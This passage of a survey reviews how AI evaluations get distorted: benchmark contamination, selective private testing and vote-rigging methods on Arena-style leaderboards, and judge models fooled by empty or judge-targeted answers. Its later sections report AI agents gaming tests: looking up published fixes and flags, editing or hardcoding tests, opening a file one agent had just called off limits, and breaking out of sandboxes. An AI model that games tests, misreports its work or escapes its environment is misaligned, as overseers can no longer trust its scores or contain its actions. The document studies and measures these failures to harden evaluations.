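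Qin and colleagues found a smaller difference. The newer model stated a possible hidden rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the figures were 34 and 6 out of 66. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the newer model listed the exact range that the hidden test checked for each of the four voices. An automatic judge counted the cases, and some may be lucky guesses, since a musician could come close to those ranges by guessing. Guessing is less likely to explain the difference between the two versions.

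### Whether contamination changes the ranking

If contamination raises every model's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested whether rankings hold, using stored answers from 47 public models to original and paraphrased versions of 3,691 questions from four benchmarks. The correlation between the rankings on the two versions was 0.997, where 1 means identical, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

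Xiao and Cheng also checked that the method could detect a leak. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions did much better on the original wording than on paraphrases. Two of these models, when added to a ranking for GSM8K, fell 10 and 17 places when scored on paraphrases. A model trained only on legitimate training questions did not fall. Among public models, Xiao and Cheng found clear signs of unequal contamination in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest effect was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which gained 16 points more from the original wording of GSM8K than a typical model did.

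A correlation of 0.997 sounds more reassuring than it is. The usual formula for a rank correlation is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is how many places each one moves. If 46 of 47 models swap places with a neighbour, Σd² is 46 and the correlation is 1 − 276 ÷ 103,776 = 0.997. A correlation this high rules out large changes across the list, but neighbouring models can still swap places, including the top two, and many readers of a leaderboard look mainly at the top.

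Despite its title, the study also provides little evidence that contamination inflated these models' scores. The method compares models with one another, so it can't detect a gain they all share, as Xiao and Cheng acknowledge. Their result would look the same whether the models had all memorised the questions equally or hardly any had memorised them.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Xiao and Cheng analysed answers that other researchers had released in 2024, from model families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Qin and colleagues tested four models from 2026, two of which lost less than 1.5 points. The studies also count different things. If a model has memorised a question but could answer it anyway, rewording the question doesn't affect its result, but the Anti-Hack score counts the answer as wrong. Both studies imply that the ranking changes when some models are much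 more contaminated than others. That was rare among the older models, and four newer ones are too few to show how common it is now.

### Rewritten and newly written questions

Paraphrasing a benchmark is easy, but it can change how hard the questions are. HellaSwag asks models to choose the most sensible ending for a short passage, and its wrong endings are designed to be tempting. Xiao and Cheng found that even clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrased version. An evaluator who took that drop as proof of memorisation would conclude that every model was contaminated, so she has to compare each model's drop with that of a model known to be clean. A developer can also defeat the check by training on paraphrases. In Xiao and Cheng's tests, models trained on the paraphrased questions showed no sign of contamination until the researchers compared them on newly written ones.

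The benchmarks LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding recent questions so that evaluators can test a model on ones published after its training data were collected. New questions may still resemble older ones. Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. Difficulty also varies between editions, which makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one unless somebody retests the old one. Once an edition is public, later models can train on it.

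Another approach needs no questions at all. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measure how well base models predict newly published text, such as news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. They express the result as a compression rate, because a program can use a model's predictions to store text in less space, and better predictions save more:

compression rate = 100 × (−Σ log₂ pᵢ) ÷ (8 × number of bytes)

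Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. At 8 bits per byte, a 1,000-byte document takes up 8,000 bits, so if a program can use the model's predictions to store it in 480 bits, the rate is 6%. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 samples collected in July 2026. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest average compression rate of the 25 models in their main comparison, at 6.00%. Models with fewer than a billion parameters had rates of 8.6% to 9.9%. Models that compressed technical text better tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

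The name "Uncheatable" is too strong. New text often repeats old text, especially in code, and Tan and colleagues accept that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a text is new to a model. A developer could train heavily on the same kinds of writing, and any model trained after July 2026 may have seen the samples themselves. The test also requires the model's token probabilities, which companies don't always reveal. Predicting the text of a scientific paper well is also different from answering a question about it, and most chatbot users want answers to questions.

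### Private questions

An evaluator can keep her questions secret. If a model's weights are public, she can run it on her own computers, and the questions never leave them. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, she has to send the developer every question, though not the answers. The developer could store the questions, pay experts to solve them and train its next model on the results. A contract can forbid this, but she would find it hard to check whether the developer had kept to it.

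A test writer can limit the risk of questions ending up in the training data by using new questions for each test or by holding some back until the model is finished. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the test writer to write good ones and not to share them with a favoured company.

### Markers and planted questions

The publisher of a benchmark can help developers keep test questions out of their training data by putting a unique string of characters, called a canary, in every file. Developers can then search for the string and discard any page that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, it must have trained on one of those files or on a page that quotes the string. Canaries don't help when somebody copies the questions to another website without the string, or when a developer who wants to train on the questions deletes the string.

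Wei and colleagues suggest that developers should also plant some test questions in the training data on purpose. Because the developer knows which questions are there and how many copies of each, it can measure how its model behaves on memorised questions. It can then estimate how likely it is that the model has memorised any other question, and correct the score:

corrected score = (1/n) × Σ [cᵢqᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)yᵢ]

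For question i, cᵢ is the estimated probability that it leaked, qᵢ is the estimated probability that a clean model would get it right, and yᵢ is 1 if the tested model got it right and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose 30 of 100 questions leaked and the model got all of those right, along with 42 of the other 70. Its score is 72%. If the leaked questions were hard and the model would have got only 12 of them right without the leak, the fair score is (42 + 12) ÷ 100 = 54%. Leaving out the leaked questions gives 42 ÷ 70 = 60%, which is too high because the remaining questions are easier. The Anti-Hack score, in which all leaked questions count as wrong, is 42%, which is too low. The formula gives 54% if its estimates are accurate.

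In Wei and colleagues' simulations, as few as 10 planted examples were enough to calibrate a simple memorisation detector, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked as well as planted test questions. Estimating how a model would have answered if it had never seen the test questions took much more data. The detectors were also weak for questions that had leaked only once, so the corrected score is least reliable when few copies have leaked. Only the developer can plant the examples, and a developer who wanted an inflated score would have no reason to do so.

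## Scores from human votes and judge models

Essays and conversations have no list of correct answers, so evaluators ask people, or a language model acting as judge, which of two answers is better. When visitors to a website supply the questions, new ones arrive every day, so the test is harder to memorise.

The best-known ranking by votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and later changed its name to LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

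### From votes to a rating

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and predicts the result of any comparison from the gap between two ratings. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, use this form:

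chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200, the chance that A wins a vote against B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 64%. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The ratings also give a prediction for two models that voters never compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, then C is 200 points below A, and A should beat C in 76% of votes.

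After 1,000 votes against equal opponents, a model's rating has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Models near the top often differ by less than that.

A judge model can replace human voters. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. A length-controlled win rate, which uses a linear model to remove the advantage of long answers, had a correlation of 0.98 with the Chatbot Arena ranking. Other judge models check a model's reply to a question against a correct answer. Developers also use those verdicts as rewards in training.

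### Testing in private and publishing the best

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

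Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result, as it does with random seeds. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures: about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20. The gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had picked that amount arbitrarily.

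The researchers also tested the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. This is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best of many scores benefits from that noise. If 20 identical copies received 1,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. It adds that this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model.

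New votes don't remove the gain if the versions really differ. LMArena considers that gain legitimate, because the site is supposed to help developers find their best model. But the "best" version is the one the site's visitors like most, and a developer with 27 versions can learn a lot about what they like.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled this version experimental, and it differed from the one released to the public. TechCrunch reported that it was "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* says that many users mistook it for the public model, then noticed that the public model lacked its expressive,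 emoji-filled answers.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to give longer and more engaging answers. It also added the public version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

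The ranking misled anyone who expected to get the same model from Meta, even though visitors apparently did prefer the experimental version and no one had to tamper with the votes.

### Who sees the prompts

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the site sends to the model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

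LMArena objected that the paper put the share of open models at under 9%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The data are useful because prompts recur. Visitors repeated 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared each version with an open model from Meta. They used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

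| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

After training on Arena prompts, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while its score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell slightly. LMArena replied that the wins are no evidence about human voters because a judge model picked the winners. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its results had a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's ranking. That correlation makes a gain among human voters likely, but the size of the gain is unknown. The model may also have become better at answering Arena prompts, which would help people who ask similar questions.

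The researchers also complained about models that the site had stopped showing. They counted 205, although the site listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, which can distort the other models' ratings. In a simulation with four models, where the prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

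### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit each developer to about three private versions at a time, but it has done neither. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, LMArena still lets developers test several versions, gives them the results privately and shares conversations with them to help them improve their models.

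Arena did change other rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the rating calculation has given less weight to comparisons that occur often. Since September 2025, the site has marked a score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, and it removes the mark after enough new votes. It now also publishes a list of retired models. Public models now usually have an equal chance of appearing, whereas higher-rated ones had a better chance under the policy in LMArena (2025).

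The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also cover a repeat of the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until a new evaluation.

### Rigging the vote

Dishonest voters can also try to promote a particular model, but they first have to recognise it, because the site hides the names. Asking a model who it is usually works, but the site discards votes when an answer reveals the name. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a less obvious method. The researchers collected 50 answers to the same prompt from the target model and 50 from other models, then trained a classifier on the word counts. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most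 of the models they tried with more than 95% accuracy.

The task is even easier for a model's owner, which can log everything its model writes and check whether one of the two answers is in the log.

The researchers didn't touch the real leaderboard. They added dishonest votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones and counted how many it took to move a model:

| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts submitted |
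|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The numbers in the last column are much larger because the attacker votes only when the target appears, and with 129 models that happens about once in 65 comparisons. Models at the bottom are easier to move because they have fewer votes.

Min and colleagues found a way to use the other 64 comparisons, in which the target does not appear. All the ratings are calculated together, so a vote between two models also slightly shifts the ratings of the rest. An attacker who wants to overtake a rival can, for example, vote against that rival whenever it appears. In an idealised test where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes moved the target up by about ten places, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared.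 In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to recognise them, the average rise was five places with access to past votes and three without. These targets were mid-ranking or weak models, so the results give little indication of how easily someone could take first place.

Safeguards mainly make an attack more expensive. The 2025 study of voting-based leaderboards puts the cost at:

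cost = cost of the classifier + (N ÷ m) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action

Here N is the number of actions and m is the number the site allows per account. On a site with no protection, the attacker needs one account and pays little more than the $440 for training the classifier. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, going from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. If it also rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000 in total.

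A site can also look for people whose votes differ from everybody else's. An attacker can avoid detection by following the public ranking whenever the target isn't involved. The researchers therefore suggest publishing slightly wrong ratings, so that an attacker who copies them makes recognisable mistakes. Larger errors expose more attackers but give honest readers a worse ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for clear underdogs, but even with the strictest version, their attackers still gained six or seven places.

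Chatbot Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. It already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote. In July 2025 it strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and for prompts that ask a model's identity, which account for less than 4%. In September it began removing the votes of people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

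### Longer, neater and more cheerful

An answer can win votes because it is long, has neat headings and bullet points, or sounds friendly, even if its content is no better. LMSYS, which then ran Arena, asked in *Does style matter?* (2024) why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. It reported that when it adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

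The adjustment adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. If s measures some feature of an answer, such as its length, the gap between two models becomes:

gap = R_A − R_B + c × (s_A − s_B)

The computer estimates c and the ratings together from the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 70 points. If A's answers are usually longer and the extra length is worth an estimated 50 points, A's adjusted lead is 20 points. We would then expect A to win 53% of the time when the answers are equally long.

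The site later extended the method to the number of emojis and to sentiment, which it rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Sentiment measures flattery only roughly, because praise for a bad poem sounds as positive as praise for a good one.

Chen, Chiang and Li, researchers at LMArena, acknowledge in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) that positive answers may also tend to be better. If so, adjusting for sentiment takes away some credit that a model deserves. The same is true of length, because thorough answers are often long. Style also affects votes differently depending on the task, which is why LMArena went back to unadjusted ratings in August 2025 for its leaderboard of models that search the web.

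Arena has since found biases unrelated to how an answer is written. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left in these comparisons, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena corrects for both biases by adding further terms to the formula.

### Judges that pass empty answers

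Judge models can make mistakes that few human voters would. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports the results of testing a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every question, on three benchmarks that use judge models. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers wrote the answer without using the benchmarks' questions.

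A judge model reads the answer as part of its own prompt, so text written for the judge can change the verdict without answering the question. Hidden instructions to AI reviewers work the same way. Correcting for length didn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't depend on length. AlpacaEval's 0.98 correlation with human votes was calculated from genuine attempts to answer the questions, so it didn't reflect this weakness.

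A judge model can fail even when it is given the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty replies on five sets of reasoning questions. Some were only a word or phrase announcing that a solution would follow. Judges including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B marked some of the ten replies as correct.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes this to the judge answering the question itself instead of assessing the reply. Larger models did so more often, which made them worse judges in this respect. The survey adds that a model in training can discover such replies on its own and end up writing little else, because each one earns a reward.

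The 2025 paper also offers a remedy. The researchers cut off model answers near the beginning, labelled the fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained judge almost never accepted an empty reply and still did well on ordinary ones. Its training data included the kind of reply used in the test, so it may be less reliable against other kinds of tricks.

There seem to be no published results for the judge models of 2026 on either test. Newer models may do better, but if larger models really are more prone to this mistake, greater ability alone won't fix it. Evaluators can easily check a judge for it by mixing some empty answers in with the real ones. Evaluators continue to give judges more work. In October 2026, Arena replaced a set of fixed rules for deciding whether an agent's command had failed with a judge model, because the rules were sometimes wrong.

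## Agents that pass benchmark tests without doing the task

When the task is to write a program, evaluators don't need a judge, because they can run the program and check what it does. An agent benchmark gives the agent a written task, such as a bug report, and a working environment, usually an isolated computer with the code, a command line and sometimes internet access. When the agent finishes, automatic tests check its work. The score is the share of tasks on which every test passes.

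Tests check only part of what a task requires. Suppose an agent has to write a spam filter, and the tests are ten messages labeled as spam or not spam. An agent that can see the tests could write a program that stores those ten messages and their labels, which would pass every test but couldn't filter any other mail. The agent could also copy someone else's filter from the web or change the tests.

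*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), divides cheating by agents into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer somewhere it wasn't meant to look. In grader gaming, it passes the tests without doing the task.

An agent can learn to pass tests without doing the task even if its developer didn't intend it. Developers often train agents by rewarding them when tests pass, which can reinforce any trick that makes the tests pass. CAISI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that learned such tricks in training, including writing the expected answers directly into the code.

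### Looking up the published fix

SWE-bench is a popular benchmark made from real bugs in open-source software. The agent has to fix each bug and pass the tests that came with the project's own repair. SWE-bench Pro is a harder version with longer changes. Programmers fixed these bugs long ago, so the repairs are on the web. They can also be in the project's history, a record of every change to the code, if the benchmark's makers forget to remove the later entries.

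In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post for the coding-software company Cursor, Jain measured how often agents use these sources. A language model reviewed 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 on its highest effort setting, without information about which attempts had passed. It classified 63% of the successful solutions as having retrieved the known fix. The agent found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in 9%.

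Jain then removed the history and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point.

If the 63% share applies to Opus 4.8's score of 87.1%, retrieved fixes account for about 55 points (0.63 × 87.1). The model lost only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve them, so it could evidently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would give a score of 32%, which is far too low, just as the Anti-Hack score was too low for memorised questions.

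Retrieval can still change a ranking. Jain also tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth with the usual access and last with restricted access.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it has its own benchmark based on private code and the post recommends benchmarks of that kind. But the post also reports that Cursor's model lost more points on SWE-bench Pro than any other model in the study. Jain also notes that the audit used old copies of the tasks, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history, and that agents cheated more when told to work without stopping.

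Other groups have confirmed the leak, but not the 63% figure. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the makers of DeepSWE, a rival benchmark, which attributed 18–25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro to the project history. Poolside, another developer of coding models, reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four agent benchmarks it used exposed solutions through the history or web search. It removed the history and found no significant cheating by its own models.

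*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes two efforts to repair the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. One, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocks websites that host code, hides leftover test files and corrects 102 tasks. It started from reported faults, including those in an OpenAI audit that estimated about 30% of the original tasks were broken. The other is V2 itself, for which experts checked every task.

An agent sometimes doesn't have to search for the answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, in which the bug report contained the fix word for word.

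### Walkthroughs for hacking puzzles

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests. In each, the agent must find a secret string, called a flag, by attacking a practice system or examining its files. Contestants often publish walkthroughs afterwards, some of which include the flag.

In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its old Cybench logs for cheating and checked the successful cases by hand. It found that agents had solved a puzzle by cheating in 0.3% of the logs, a figure it calls a lower bound. GPT-5 did so three times and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, once. Failed attempts to take a shortcut were much more common, and every model tried to guess at least one flag.

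Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, got a far higher figure in July 2026. They gave 22 models a web search tool and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles, under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 attempts in total. A language model read the transcript of each attempt, a program searched it for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the agent searched for the puzzle's published solution or looked for the flag in the files of its test environment. They allowed agents to read about hacking techniques in general.

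When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved it, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times. The most extreme case was GPT-5.4, which passed ten puzzles but only two without cheating. When they told it not to cheat, it passed 11, nine of them without cheating. It could therefore probably solve closer to nine puzzles than two, although chance can change a model's result by about four puzzles between runs.

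Whether these agents broke any rule is also debatable, since they had a search tool and nobody had told them not to look for solutions. Passing a test with a walkthrough is poor evidence of hacking skill either way, but if no rule was broken, it is weaker evidence that a model will disobey instructions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models explicit rules in its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested broke the rules at least sometimes. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

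### Impossible tasks and planted answers

Deciding what counts as cheating is easier if an honest agent can't pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore changes the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. Under the instructions, the agent must follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if it finds a faulty one, so any agent that passes has broken the instructions.

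*ImpossibleBench* made SWE-bench tasks impossible by changing one expected test result in each, and GPT-5 still passed 76% of them. It passed 2.9% of short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test inputs and handled them differently.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, object that an agent may see a contradictory test as a mistake and repair it openly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this in one ImpossibleBench transcript. It disobeyed an instruction by reversing a faulty test, but it mentioned the change in its final summary.

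Their own benchmark uses tasks that look possible and contain a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent has to locate a photograph from visual clues, but the image file contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the pointer, but reading the second file counts as cheating. Most prompts only imply that the agent should work independently, for instance by presenting the task as a job interview.

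The cheating score, averaged over ten task categories, ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. A single model's behavior could vary widely between categories. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every attempt at office work but in only 2% of board games. In the software category, where the project history contained the fix, the rate was 0% for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, and 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

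An agent told to get the highest possible score might reasonably think it can use any file it finds. Phan and colleagues reply that a job applicant understands the rules of an interview without being given a list of everything that is forbidden. At least one agent did understand that a file was off limits. After a checking program rejected seven of its protein designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next step.

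### Why the rates differ so much

The published rates measure different things:

| Study | What counted as cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Solving a Cybench puzzle by cheating | 0.3% of all attempts |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passing a Cybench puzzle after any cheating step | 37.1% of passes |
| AISI | Trying to break the rules of a hacking test | 14.1% of attempts by GPT-5.4 |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passing a test that contradicts the task | 76% of tasks for GPT-5 |
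| Phan and colleagues | Mostly, trying to use a planted answer | 11.2% to 77.9%, depending on the model |

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from their different denominators. Kouremetis and colleagues' 78 passes make up 15.4% of all 506 attempts (22 × 23), which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure. CAISI counted only solutions that depended on cheating, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues also counted passes in which the agent searched for a solution but might have succeeded without it. CAISI's models were also older and had to reach the web through general programming tools instead of a search tool.

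Instructions also have a large effect on how often agents try to cheat. In the Dreadnode experiment, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of puzzles when the instructions didn't mention cheating, 30.4% when told not to, and 8.7% when threatened with automatic failure. AISI's 14.1% for the same model falls within that range.

Agents also cheat more when they have a better opportunity. Kouremetis and colleagues cite 2025 tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models gamed the scoring in 0.7% of attempts at general tasks but more than 30% of attempts at research engineering tasks. On some of the research engineering tasks, where the model could see how the scoring worked, the rate was 100%, according to R&D World.

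The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can also change the result. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate in CheatBench was 41.6% with its maker's harness and 96.6% with a general one.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Stronger models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and also used fewer of those they discovered. But neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear trend, and one of the newest models in CheatBench had the lowest cheating rate. AISI suspects that cheating depends on the details of a model's training as well as its ability.

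### Passing the visible tests

An agent can also pass the tests it is given and still produce a program that doesn't work. For Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, agents built 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked. These visible tests checked each feature separately, while a second, hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check that it can join two tables, and a hidden one that it can join them, group the results and filter the groups in a single query. The measure is:

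gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. With the coding agent Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points. Gaps tended to be wider for larger programs, reaching at most 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs, and weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones.

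Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between results on visible and hidden tests "reward hacking", which is too broad. One agent clearly gamed the tests, with a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up stored answers to them. But an agent that tries to build a real database and connects its parts incorrectly also passes more visible tests than hidden ones. Whatever its cause, the gap shows how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

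Even the hidden tests in a benchmark can set a lower standard than the people who maintain the software. In March 2026, METR reported an experiment in which four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) written by AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved 68% of the human patches.

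METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers approved for 34% of tasks had an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' test scores were about 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted approval rates. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or broke other parts of the program, while others didn't fix the bug.

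These patches may not have involved any cheating. METR points out that human programmers can revise their work after a review, while the models had only one attempt, so it doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable patches. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may have changed since.

### What reduces cheating

Removing access to the answers is the most direct remedy, and Jain's experiment shows how much it can lower a score. Kouremetis and colleagues cite another benchmark on which securing the environment cut successful exploits by 87.7%. But programmers normally use the web and the project history, and a sealed test doesn't measure how well an agent uses them.

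Isolation also has to stop the agent from breaking out. AISI once ran a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's own systems by writing and running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor.

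The grader also needs protection from the agent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) explains that SWE-bench accepted test results from an environment that the agent's patch could alter, so a patch could make failed tests appear to pass. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers avoid this during training by testing each patch in a separate environment. A judge model then inspects the patches that pass, and those it identifies as hacks earn no reward. The report gives no measurement of how much this helps.

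In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut the success rate of cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. Agents could then no longer cheat by editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised the test inputs.

Hidden tests help only if they are thorough. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Pro V2 still accepted wrong fixes on 23 of 100 sampled tasks after 404 hours of repairs. The audit found wrong fixes that passed on only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

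Telling agents not to cheat is easy and often works. In the Dreadnode experiment, the share of puzzles on which agents tried to cheat fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with a plain instruction and to 8.5% with a threat of automatic failure. The share they solved honestly rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the instruction and to 34.4% with the threat. Most of the decline in cheating came from agents searching the web less, but the number of attempts in which they searched their own test environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20.

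A summary of the experiment by Kouremetis (2026) on Dreadnode's website says that the instructions increased cheating in four models, but the paper attributes such increases to chance.

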